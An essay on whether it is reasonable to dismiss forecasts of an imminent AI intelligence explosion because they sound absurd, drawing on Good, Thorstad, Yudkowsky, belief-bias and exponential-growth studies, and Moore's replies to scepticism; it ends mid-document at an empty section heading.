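# Does sounding absurd count against an imminent intelligence explosion?

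## The claim, the heuristic and the terms of the dispute

An intelligence explosion is a sustained, accelerating rise in AI systems' abilities, caused by AI improving AI. Some researchers think one could begin within a few years. Other people reject the idea because it sounds absurd, often without examining the reasoning behind it. The dispute is partly about AI itself and partly about how much sounding absurd should count against the idea.

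In a typical exchange, one person argues for an imminent intelligence explosion in steps. AI systems already write much of the software used to build new AI systems, and they are getting better at the rest of the research. Once they can do nearly all of it, each generation will do the work faster than the last, so the next will arrive sooner. A few years later, machines will be far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task. The listener checks each step and can't find a bad one, but she still doesn't believe the conclusion. Machines that outthink everybody by the end of the decade sound to her like the plot of a film, and she trusts that reaction more than her ability to find a flaw in someone else's reasoning. She is using the nonabsurdity heuristic, which is to reject, or heavily discount, any claim that seems absurd on its face.

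Both speakers have counterparts in print. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years, and they think this could compress years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030, and calls this "a wild claim" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). On the other side is the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). Unlike the listener, Newport also gives a reason, which is that nobody knows how to build such a machine. Most sceptics who write at length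 also give reasons. The philosopher Dan Williams comes closer to stating the bare rule. "Crazy things rarely happen," he writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), though he adds that he knows of no knockdown sceptical argument.

### Good's machine and the singularity hypothesis

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile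 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most of this argument follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't settle how much each better machine would speed up the arrival of the next. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could become very slow, a possibility Good passes over when he writes "unquestionably". Later critics have raised this objection.

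Good acknowledged that his remarks "might appear fanciful to some readers", and he found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be a waste of money, but replied that one could probably have an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the cost. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

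Philosophers now discuss a more demanding descendant of Good's idea, the singularity hypothesis. In the version that David Thorstad sets out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), it has three parts:

- Self-improvement: artificial agents become able to raise their own general intelligence.
- Sustained acceleration: their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and goes on doing so for a long time.
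- A sharp break in history: the growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and human destiny depends on them.

"Accelerating" growth can be exponential or hyperbolic. Under exponential growth, intelligence rises by a fixed percentage each year, so the yearly gains get bigger, but the growth can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising. If *I* is the level of intelligence and *k* a constant, exponential growth follows the rule d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and the simplest hyperbolic growth follows d*I*/d*t* = *kI*². Under the hyperbolic rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite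 time. In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No real machine would reach infinity, but advocates need the growth to last only until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The philosopher David Chalmers has described that gap as at least as large as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse.

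Chan and colleagues make a much weaker claim. Their explosion is a dramatic speed-up in AI progress, with no required endpoint. Someone could find the mouse comparison incredible but a few years' progress in a few months only surprising. The singularity hypothesis asserts more, so it is less probable, and a good reason to dismiss it may not be a good reason to dismiss the weaker claim. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims as highly contentious but deserving of serious consideration.

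### Four claims that travel together

In conversation people slide between four different claims:

1. An intelligence explosion is possible.
2. One will happen at some time.
3. One will happen soon.
4. It would be a catastrophe.

The listener objects mainly to "soon". An intelligence explosion can't be more likely to happen soon than to happen at all, or more likely to happen than to be possible. To use invented figures, a person could consistently give a 95 percent chance that an explosion is possible, a 50 percent chance that one ever happens and a 3 percent chance that one happens before 2030. Whether an explosion would be catastrophic is a separate question, because one could come soon and go well.

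Good took a position on each. He thought an ultraintelligent machine was possible and judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was less definite about the consequences. He opened by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he also wrote that it was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant. The century ended without the machine, which refutes his date and is a reason to be wary of other people's dates. It does not weaken the claim that such a machine is possible, and it barely weakens the claim that someone will build one at some time.

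Critics also differ in what they claim. Thorstad gives the singularity hypothesis little credence but denies that his reasons show it to be physically impossible. Newport says that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, and that if they are, building them still requires many key innovations. That requirement counts against superintelligence arriving soon only if people have to produce the innovations. Proponents expect AI systems to produce them, an idea Newport dismisses as an old futurist trope, so the underlying disagreement is about what AI systems could achieve by doing AI research.

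Predictions of catastrophe cause the most confusion, because human extinction sounds the most like science fiction and makes the forecast of fast progress seem stranger too. Newport wrote his essay the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that whether AI will transform society at all comes before whether the change will be good or bad, and they complain that public debate routinely skips the first question. People can also worry about the risks without being convinced that an explosion is coming. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most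 severe and urgent risks from AI, yet the academics in the group were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

"Soon" can refer to several forecasts. Williams separates imminent self-improvement, in which AI systems take over most AI research and progress speeds up, from imminent superintelligence and from an imminent transformation of the world outside the laboratory. A reader can accept the speed-up without accepting the transformation. The dates people give also refer to different stages. Chan and colleagues use "few years" for the time until AI systems do most AI research, and they leave open whether an explosion follows. Patel uses 2030 as the date for superintelligence.

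### Arguments, probabilities and two ways of forecasting

A heuristic is a quick rule that works often enough to be worth using without checking each case. For example, most people delete an email from a stranger who offers them an inheritance. They judge the offer by its surface plausibility, which is how likely it seems before anyone examines it, and they are nearly always right. Very occasionally, the email is from a lawyer handling a relative's estate. Absurdity bias is the error of letting surface absurdity override better information, as when someone keeps deleting the lawyer's emails after a court has confirmed the will.

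An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that every shop in this street closes on Sundays, that the bakery is in this street, and that the bakery therefore closes on Sundays. The argument is valid, but anyone who buys a loaf there on a Sunday knows that a premise is false, though perhaps not which one. Similarly, a listener who can find no bad step in an argument for an imminent intelligence explosion may accept that it is valid and still doubt that it is sound.

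Doubt comes in degrees, and probability theory gives a way to keep track of them. Suppose a friend says she has just seen a wolf in the city park. Before she spoke, the chance of a wolf there that evening was, say, 1 in 100,000. This is the prior probability. If there were a wolf, she would report it with probability 0.8; if there were none, she would mistake a large dog for one and report that with probability 0.001. The likelihood ratio of her report is 0.8 divided by 0.001, or 800. Bayes' theorem then says how to revise the prior:

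posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of about 1 to 100,000 become about 1 to 125, so the posterior probability, meaning the probability after her report, is roughly 0.8 percent. Her report has made a wolf about 800 times more likely, but the animal is still very probably a dog. If she then produces a photograph that is 500 times as probable with a wolf in the park as without one, the odds rise to 4 to 1 in favour of a wolf.

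Good was an early advocate of this way of reasoning. In the same 1965 paper, he held that a rational person should consider both priors and likelihoods in every practical inference, and recalled that very few statisticians had accepted this in 1950. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could change his mind. No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, so "absurd" has to mean a small probability above zero if evidence is ever to correct that judgement.

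In the dispute over an intelligence explosion, the argument itself is part of the evidence. How much a listener should be swayed by an argument in which she sees no flaw depends on how much more often she would meet one if its conclusion were true than if it were false. If clever people can build such arguments for nearly anything, that ratio is close to 1, and she is right to barely change her mind. If arguments for false conclusions usually contain a flaw she could spot, failing to find one should make her considerably more confident in the conclusion.

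Priors often come from past cases. A couple planning a new kitchen might add up the time for each job and estimate three weeks. This is the inside view, a judgement based on the details of the case at hand. If they instead ask ten neighbours and learn that their kitchens usually took eight weeks, they are taking the outside view, with the neighbours' kitchens as the reference class. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against alarm about AI, applies the same distinction to visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Their argument is persuasive from the inside view, but they look like a cult from the outside. This outside view is looser than the kitchen one because it relies on what the visitors resemble, without counting how often people like them have been right.

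### What "reject" can mean

In Good's account of rational procedure, one estimates the probabilities of hypotheses by Bayes' theorem, then perhaps selects some for further consideration or for action, allowing for how good or bad the outcomes would be. A person can reject a claim at any of these stages, by giving it a low probability, declining to investigate it, or declining to act on it.

Thorstad is making a claim about probability. He thinks low credence is appropriate until advocates produce much stronger evidence. The mathematician David Sumpter was making a different claim when he called talk of an intelligence explosion "nonsense" in a 2013 guest post. His host, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, took him to mean that the event was very unlikely, and answered in *No nonsense* (2013). Sumpter replied in the comments that he didn't know whether it would happen. He had used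 "nonsense" as a research funder might, for a field with too little data to build a model on. He added that an experiment with an entirely predictable outcome would also fail his test. Whether to investigate something depends on how much one could learn, and a low probability doesn't settle that.

Declining to act on a possibility is different from judging it improbable. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has said that there is "no rational basis for concern" about AI becoming smarter than people, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than us. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), Häggström finds this ambiguous. She could mean that the probability of this happening by 2030 is insignificant, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. The essay *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* reports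 that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, it is usually unclear whether they think there is no real risk or think it is right to ignore one.

A family that puts the chance of a serious fire this year at 1 in 300 doesn't expect a fire, but still buys insurance. Similarly, Chan and colleagues concede that much is uncertain and ask governments to prepare because the stakes are high. A sceptic who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at one in twenty and another who puts it at one in a million would both say in conversation that they don't believe it will happen. The first has given Chan and colleagues no reason to withdraw their request, but the second may have.

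## What it means to call a conclusion absurd

When the listener in the earlier example calls the forecast of an imminent intelligence explosion absurd, she means that it has low surface plausibility, which is to say that it seems very unlike the things that happen. The word also has other senses, which people easily confuse with this one.

Mathematicians call a supposition absurd when it leads to a contradiction. To show that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, they suppose that it equals *p*/*q* in lowest terms and deduce that *p* and *q* are both even. A fraction in lowest terms can't have two even parts, so the supposition is false, and no later evidence can change that. The reference entry *Absurd* also lists much weaker refutations under the same name, such as showing that a theory predicts something nobody observes, or that a policy has results that conflict with common sense or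 morality. The case against an intelligence explosion is of a weaker kind, since even Thorstad doesn't say that the singularity hypothesis contradicts itself.

A conclusion can have a low measured probability without seeming absurd. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) imagines someone drawing a number at random from the first million and getting 282,058. The chance of that is one in a million, but the result would surprise nobody. Unfamiliar things needn't seem absurd either. Few people would be surprised by a beetle of an unknown species, but they would be surprised by a beetle that did long division. An intelligence explosion would be unfamiliar, and it also conflicts with the ordinary expectation that people do the inventing and take years to do it.

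Sometimes "absurd" expresses moral disgust. Someone who says it would be absurd for a company to build a machine that could kill billions of people may mean that doing so would be monstrous. That is a reason to stop the company, but it doesn't show that the company will fail to build the machine.

### From "implausible" to "one in a thousand"

The best-known discussion of the heuristic is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). A reader commented there that calling a prediction "absurd" can mean either that it lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The commenter thought that low surface plausibility is some evidence against a prediction, but that it can never on its own justify giving a prediction about the distant future so small a probability.

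Suppose someone gives a claim even odds, then lowers its probability to one in a thousand only because it sounds absurd. By Bayes' theorem, she is treating that impression as about a thousand times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. If half of the false claims of this kind sound absurd to her, only about one in 2,000 of the true ones can. She may have other grounds for starting below even odds, but then her very low probability comes mostly from those grounds, and she can say what they are.

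Another commenter pointed out how much such confidence hurts a forecaster's score when it is misplaced. Suppose that "absurd" means a probability of 1 percent, and that one in ten of the claims a person calls absurd comes true. Over ten such claims, she gave the actual outcomes a combined probability of 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.9 percent. If she had said 10 percent each time, that probability would have been 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9 percent, which is four times as high. If by "absurd" she means one in a thousand, the combined probability is 39 times lower than if she had said 10 percent. Nearly all of the loss comes from the one claim that came true.

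Another commenter wanted to reserve "absurd" for claims that contradict an organising principle of a system of thought, so that accepting one puts the whole system in doubt. This fits some reactions to the singularity hypothesis. A person who came to believe that machines would outthink everybody by 2030 would have to reconsider her pension, her children's schooling and most of what she expects from life. The commenter said that such a claim may still be true, and that evidence for it needs deliberate attention because people will feel a strong urge to dismiss it.

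### Yudkowsky's account, and a helium balloon

People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. If they hear about a shy man who loves order, they guess that he is a librarian, although there are far more salesmen. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic. Yudkowsky suggests that judgements of absurdity apply it in reverse, so that an outcome seems less probable the less it resembles what usually comes of something. His examples are eggs that unscramble themselves, water that flows upward, dead people who come back to life and machines that think.

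He also suspects that people are most sensitive to absurdity when it would mean that a plan will fail or that someone is cheating. If a man says he saw a little blue man in the street, you merely find him odd. If he says the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold in return for your wallet, you become hostile. Yudkowsky thinks this may explain why people object so fiercely to forecasts about technology. In 1913 the inventor Lee de Forest was charged with fraud for selling shares in a radio telephone company. His accusers called his prediction that voices would soon cross the Atlantic "absurd and deliberately misleading". Yudkowsky offers no experiments to support these conjectures.

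He grants that the heuristic usually works, since very few objects fall upward. He argues that it becomes absurdity bias in three circumstances. A helium balloon is a convenient test for each.

A known law can give us reason to accept a conclusion that looks absurd. A party balloon of 14 litres displaces about 17 grams of air. The helium in it weighs a little over 2 grams and the rubber about 3, so the air pushes it up with more force than gravity pulls it down. Anyone who can do this sum should expect the balloon to rise, however strange that looks.

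Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an intelligence explosion. Anyone can weigh helium and air, but the rule of hyperbolic growth yields a date only by assuming what the two sides disagree about, that each gain in ability speeds up the next one by enough. The sceptic can't rely on known physical laws either, since nobody has shown that they rule out machines far cleverer than people. Yudkowsky remarked that none of the surprises of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, known since 1850. One commenter replied that nuclear reactions did break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

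People can find a conclusion absurd because they ignore abstract evidence for it. Someone who knows no physics should believe a careful report of 500 balloon releases in which every balloon went up. Yudkowsky's own example is people who can't accept studies finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, because everybody knows that medicine cures.

For an intelligence explosion, the relevant evidence includes measurements of how much AI research AI systems can already do. A person shows absurdity bias by refusing to look at these measurements because of where they might lead, but not by looking and finding the evidence weak. The balloon report records the very thing in question, balloons rising, whereas nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so forecasting one from today's measurements takes a further argument.

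**Surface rules may not hold over the range of a forecast.** "Things fall when you let go of them" is reliable for cups and stones, but it fails for anything lighter than the air it displaces. "Balloons go up" also fails a few miles higher, where the balloon bursts or stops climbing. The range of a forecast is a stretch of time, and Yudkowsky says that surface rules are unstable over fifty years. He concludes that calling things absurd has predicted the future worse than admitting ignorance would have.

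But an imminent explosion would happen within the next few years, and most surface rules do hold for that long. Someone who always predicts that daily life will look much the same in four years will usually be right. Yudkowsky's point is therefore a better defense of the claim that an explosion will happen some day than of the claim that it will happen soon. Advocates can answer that the rules in AI change faster than those of daily life, which may well be true, but showing it requires evidence about AI. One commenter complained that the essay takes for granted an answer to the hard question of which aspects of the world keep their surface rules, and for how long.

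### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Psychologists have measured how much an unbelievable conclusion distorts people's judgement of the reasoning behind it. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates short passages written like newspaper articles, each containing two premises. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed.

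One argument had the premises that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive. This is valid, though the conclusion is hard to believe. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the logic the same but gives a conclusion that is easy to believe, that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The invalid arguments also had versions with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, checked whether details of the design had produced the result. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the conclusion.

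| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 students | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 64 students | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 32 students | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the smallest experiment, acceptance of a valid argument fell by half when its conclusion was hard to believe. Among the students who thought aloud as they worked, those who talked only about the conclusion misjudged such arguments 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those who worked from the premises to the conclusion. Going through the steps reduced the bias a good deal but didn't remove it. Someone who rejects the argument for an intelligence explosion may likewise be reacting to its conclusion while she thinks she is assessing its steps.

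Most students in the table also accepted invalid arguments for things they already thought true, and a person to whom an explosion sounds natural is open to the same mistake. One explanation, which Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. If so, a sense of absurdity is useful because it makes people check the logic. But Evans and colleagues found only slight evidence of this selective checking in what their students said. Leniency towards believable conclusions also can't fully explain the bias, because in the three experiments of *Necessity, possibility and belief*, people rejected unbelievable conclusions markedly more often than neutral ones, whatever the form of the argument.

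None of this shows that the listener has made an error. The students had to take the premises as true, but she is free to reject one because she is sure that the conclusion is false, like the customer who bought a loaf at the bakery on a Sunday. Cigarettes are addictive and some of them are cheap, so it can't be true that nothing addictive is cheap. A student who said so would have been correct, even though the task required accepting the premises. Philosophers call this a Moorean argument. It works well for cigarettes because everyone has ample evidence that they are addictive, but the listener has no comparable evidence that there will be no intelligence explosion.

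### Misjudging growth

People also badly underestimate exponential growth, which could make forecasts of fast AI progress sound stranger than they are. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the classic experiment, conducted by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975. Participants saw a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and had to guess its value five years later by intuition. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In some versions of the task, 90 percent of participants guessed less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

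Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the errors in a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true yearly multiplier is e^*b*, people extrapolate as though it were *α*e^(*βb*). *α* varies from person to person, but *β* is about 0.2 for most people who see numbers and only 0.04 for most who see a graph. For the pollution index, *b* is 1. If *α* is also 1, a typical person who sees the numbers expects 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or about 400.

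Hanjo Hamann objected in 2022 that the numbers in the 1975 study don't follow a true exponential function, and that pollution needn't grow exponentially, so participants were free to assume a different pattern. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but say that it doesn't undermine the large body of later research.

A later experiment, reported in *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), avoids the problem by stating the growth rate. In March 2020, students at Swiss universities were told that 974 people had a disease and that the number was growing by 26 percent a day, and were asked how many would have it in 30 days. The answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000, and 90 percent of the students guessed too low. Other students read that the number doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67 percent guessed too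 low. Most students in both groups believed that the others would underestimate the growth, so knowing about the bias did not eliminate it.

Someone might accept that an AI system's ability, on some measure, will double every six months for five years, but call a thousandfold increase absurd. Ten doublings multiply the ability by 1,024, so she has accepted and rejected the same claim. Her surprise at the total is not evidence about whether the doubling will continue.

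The real dispute is whether the growth will continue, and these experiments don't bear on it. The experimenter tells participants the growth rate, so they don't have to ask where it comes from. Outside the laboratory, growth often levels off, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. The bias can also lead people to think such a limit is further away than it is. In another study that Teichman and Zamir describe, participants watched duckweed spread exponentially over a simulated pond and predicted when it would cover the surface. They expected this to take longer than it did. If AI progress is using up something scarce, such as electricity or good research ideas, the same error would make people expect the slowdown too late. Researchers have also done little work on growth that is not exponential. Teichman and Zamir only surmise that people misjudge other accelerating processes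 in a similar way, which would include the hyperbolic growth in most models of an explosion.

### Where the questioning has to stop

Alexander thinks it is impossible to give up judgements of absurdity altogether and rely on arguments. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, in his words, "the length of Ireland". A reader asked whether this was just absurdity bias, since Alexander himself believes in things that many people find absurd, including the risk from AI.

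Alexander answers that each argument rests on a premise accepted because the alternative seems absurd, and that defending this premise takes another argument of the same kind. Suppose he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. This counts against the project only if the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, and he would be assuming they can't because the alternative seems absurd. He could study Saudi building costs, but then he would be assuming that the Saudis haven't secretly developed miraculous construction methods. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but nobody could finish questioning all of them. He concludes that everyone has to trust intuitive judgement somewhere, except within a formal system with official axioms.

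Advocates of an intelligence explosion have to do this too. Someone who argues that AI systems will soon do nearly all AI research, for example, assumes that no hidden barrier will stop them just short of it, and may have little support for this beyond a feeling that such a barrier would be a strange coincidence. But some stopping points are better than others. The premise that the Saudis have no secret construction methods rests on a good deal of experience of how hard it is to hide large projects, while "Neom is absurd" rests on a first impression. Alexander stretches "absurdity" to cover every premise that a person accepts without further argument. The nonabsurdity heuristic is much narrower, and lets someone stop at the conclusion before looking at any premise.

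In public argument, Alexander would stop at the first level that the other side accepts. Hardly anyone in his audience thought Neom was a good idea, so he felt free to laugh at it. He objects when writers claim to settle a live dispute and then resort to ridicule. As a young man he looked for rebuttals of a book on extrasensory perception and found mostly sceptics calling believers morons. By this standard, "that's absurd" is a poor reply to Chan and colleagues, because plenty of informed people disagree with that judgment.

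Thinking alone is harder, and for that he offers only parts of what he calls a "mediocre answer". One is to keep score of past predictions. If things that a person gives a 1 percent chance happen a third of the time, she is dismissing ideas too early. Another is to reconsider an idea when a trusted person asks for this and supplies the facts. He also suggests occasionally checking a belief in depth even when it seems certain, in the hope that if everybody does this, somebody will catch the mistakes. Keeping score is the most objective of these, but it works best for questions that come up often and resolve quickly, and the question of an intelligence explosion does neither.

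Alexander also suggests asking why an idea has come up. Nobody has any reason to expect the number 282,058, so it needs no investigation. Neom deserves some because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, and anyone who calls the plan absurd should be able to explain the proposal. Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac king whom people are afraid to contradict. For an intelligence explosion, a sceptic has to explain why Hinton, Bengio and many people who build AI systems take the idea seriously. She might say that the companies profit from making their products sound powerful. Alexander admits that he hates this style of argument and that it always fails. Staff who profit from such forecasts have a motive to make them whether or not they are true, so their word deserves less weight, but that doesn't make an explosion any less likely than it was before they spoke.

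## When an incredible conclusion counts against its premises

A person can be right to reject an argument even though she finds no mistake in it, as the bakery's Sunday customer was. A valid argument shows only that the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. She can therefore either accept the conclusion or reject at least one premise without breaking a rule of logic.

Two people can agree that A implies B and still reason in opposite directions, one accepting A and concluding B (*modus ponens*), the other rejecting B and concluding that A is false (*modus tollens*). Gwern collects disputes of this kind in *One Man's Modus Ponens*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a pair of examples. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, mathematicians suppose that it is, reach a contradiction, and give up the supposition. Supposing that *x*² = −1 has a solution implies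 that some number is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians could have given up that supposition too, but they accepted the number and called it *i*. A fraction equal to the square root of 2 would contradict the rest of arithmetic, whereas *i* only breaks a rule that held for the numbers people had used until then. An intelligence explosion would also only break a rule that has held so far, though this is no evidence that one will happen.

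A listener can also reject the step from the premises to the conclusion. In the online discussion *One man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens*, a commenter jokingly names this reply *modus delens*. The commenter thinks it suits the arguments of conspiracy theorists, many of whom reason badly from unobjectionable premises to fantastic conclusions. It might also fit Good's argument, which leaves open how much each better machine would speed up the arrival of the next. An advocate can add a premise that the speed-up would be large enough. The argument is then valid, and the listener can ask how probable the new premise is.

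### Moore's hands and Russell's pencil

The best-known case of arguing backwards is G. E. Moore's reply to philosophers who doubt that anything exists outside the mind. In his 1939 lecture *Proof of an External World*, Moore held up his hands one at a time, saying "Here is one hand" and then "and here is another". He concluded that two human hands existed, and therefore that external things did.

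Moore called this a perfectly rigorous proof. The premise differed from the conclusion, because two hands might have existed even if he had not been holding them up. He knew the premise was true, and the conclusion followed from it. He said people accept such proofs all the time. For example, if someone doubts that a page has three misprints, you settle the matter by pointing to them. Moore admitted that he couldn't prove the premise, since he would first have to prove that he wasn't dreaming. He didn't think this mattered, because "I can know things, which I cannot prove".

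The sceptic will reply that he didn't know it. *Four Forms of Scepticism*, an essay in Moore's *Philosophical Papers* (1962), contains his answer to this. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody knows for certain that the thing in front of him is a pencil, because a malicious demon could have produced the same experience. Moore found four assumptions behind Russell's view:

1. I don't know immediately that this is a pencil, in the way I know what I seem to see.
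2. It doesn't follow logically from anything I do know immediately.
3. If so, my belief rests on reasoning from similar or past cases.
4. Nothing that rests on such reasoning is certain knowledge.

Moore agreed with all of these assumptions except the claim that reasoning from similar or past cases never gives certainty. But his reply doesn't depend on refuting that claim. He was more certain that this was a pencil than he was of any one of the four assumptions, let alone all four together, and he thought this was rational. He therefore kept his belief about the pencil and rejected the assumptions as a set. The essay ends by asking, without answering, how anyone is to decide which of two things it is rational to be more certain of.

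In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, William Lycan defends this way of arguing against the charge that it begs the question. He says a deductive proof can be no more than an invitation to compare plausibility. When some philosophers argued that time is unreal, Moore replied that he had eaten breakfast before lunch. To accept their conclusion, he would have had to trust some abstract premise about the nature of pastness, and nobody could be as sure of that as Moore was that he had eaten breakfast first. On Lycan's reading, Moore didn't need to find the false premise, or even to know exactly what the premises were.

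That is very close to the nonabsurdity heuristic, and is its most respectable defence. But Lycan lets common sense override only premises that philosophers assert without evidence. He grants that common sense once held the earth to be flat and motionless, and that explorers and astronomers corrected it. Common sense, he writes, "must yield to evidence". Several premises in the argument for an intelligence explosion are reports of what AI systems already do, so a listener can't dismiss them just because Moore was entitled to dismiss an unsupported claim about pastness.

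### Kelly's defence and Rinard's objection

The philosopher Thomas Kelly thought Moore's comparison of plausibility failed as it stood, and proposed a different defence in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision* (2005). Susanna Rinard sets out his argument and then attacks it in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*.

Kelly starts from how philosophers treat counterexamples. Many once held that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a man glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and so gets the time right. His belief is true, and he has a good reason for it, but most people would say he doesn't know the time. Philosophers gave up the principle because of single cases like this one, so Kelly argues that a judgement about one case can outweigh a principle. Accepting the sceptic's general principle about knowledge would mean giving up an enormous number of judgements about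 cases, such as that I know there is a table here or that I know I have hands. Kelly concludes that if one judgement can outweigh a principle, millions of them together surely can.

Rinard objects that many judgements can share one mistake. A gambler may have seen hundreds of runs of heads and judged after each one that tails had become more likely. He then learns the principle that independent tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to land heads. If he always kept his judgements about cases when they conflicted with a principle, he would wrongly reject this one.

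First impressions of plausibility can also reverse. The claim that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones seems obvious at first, much more so than the principle that two collections are the same size whenever their members pair off exactly. But the two conflict, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without end. People who think it through generally keep the pairing principle and give up the first claim.

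Rinard also argues that science can rely on theoretical principles, as well as evidence, to correct common sense. Most people assume that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is measuring. Special relativity contradicts this. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, preserves the assumption and makes exactly the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, which means they trust the principle that simpler theories are more credible over a piece of common sense. Projecting a trend in AI research into the future also relies on a principle of this sort, and a listener can't reject the projection merely because it isn't pure observation.

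These examples refute the rule that many judgements about cases always outweigh a principle. They don't show that Moore should have doubted his pencil, and Rinard thinks, for other reasons, that it is irrational to accept the sceptic's argument. The gambler should change his mind because reflecting on the principle lets him see where his judgements went wrong, which he could not have found out otherwise. Likewise, if reflection can reverse the listener's sense of which claim is more plausible, she can't rely on that sense before she has looked at the premises.

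### Achilles and the tortoise

People are sometimes right to reject an argument before they can find the faulty step. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one. If a tortoise starts 90 metres ahead of Achilles and moves at 1 metre a second while he runs at 10, he reaches its starting point after 9 seconds, but by then it has moved on 9 metres. He covers those 9 metres in 0.9 seconds, and by then it has moved on again. This repeats without end, so Achilles has infinitely many stages to complete and, according to the argument, never catches the tortoise.

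Everybody who had watched a race knew that this was false, and they were justified in rejecting it more than two thousand years before mathematicians, in the nineteenth century, explained exactly how infinitely many quantities can have a finite sum. The argument wrongly assumes that infinitely many stages must take forever. The stages take 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 + … seconds, which comes to 10, and Achilles draws level at the 100-metre mark. Philosophers still dispute whether the sum fully resolves the paradox, but nobody needs to settle that to know that the faster runner catches up.

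Knowing that Achilles does overtake the tortoise didn't tell anyone which of Zeno's premises was false. A spectator might have rejected the premise that Achilles must first reach the tortoise's starting point, which is true. Critics of an intelligence explosion can make the same kind of error. Under the simplest hyperbolic rule, infinitely many doublings of intelligence fit into a finite time, just as Achilles's stages do. Someone who objects that so many doublings can't fit into so short a time is repeating Zeno's mistake. A better objection is that no real machine will follow the rule for long.

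Zeno's critics had also seen runners overtake one another. They were comparing an abstract premise about infinity with something they could watch any afternoon.

### The incredulous stare

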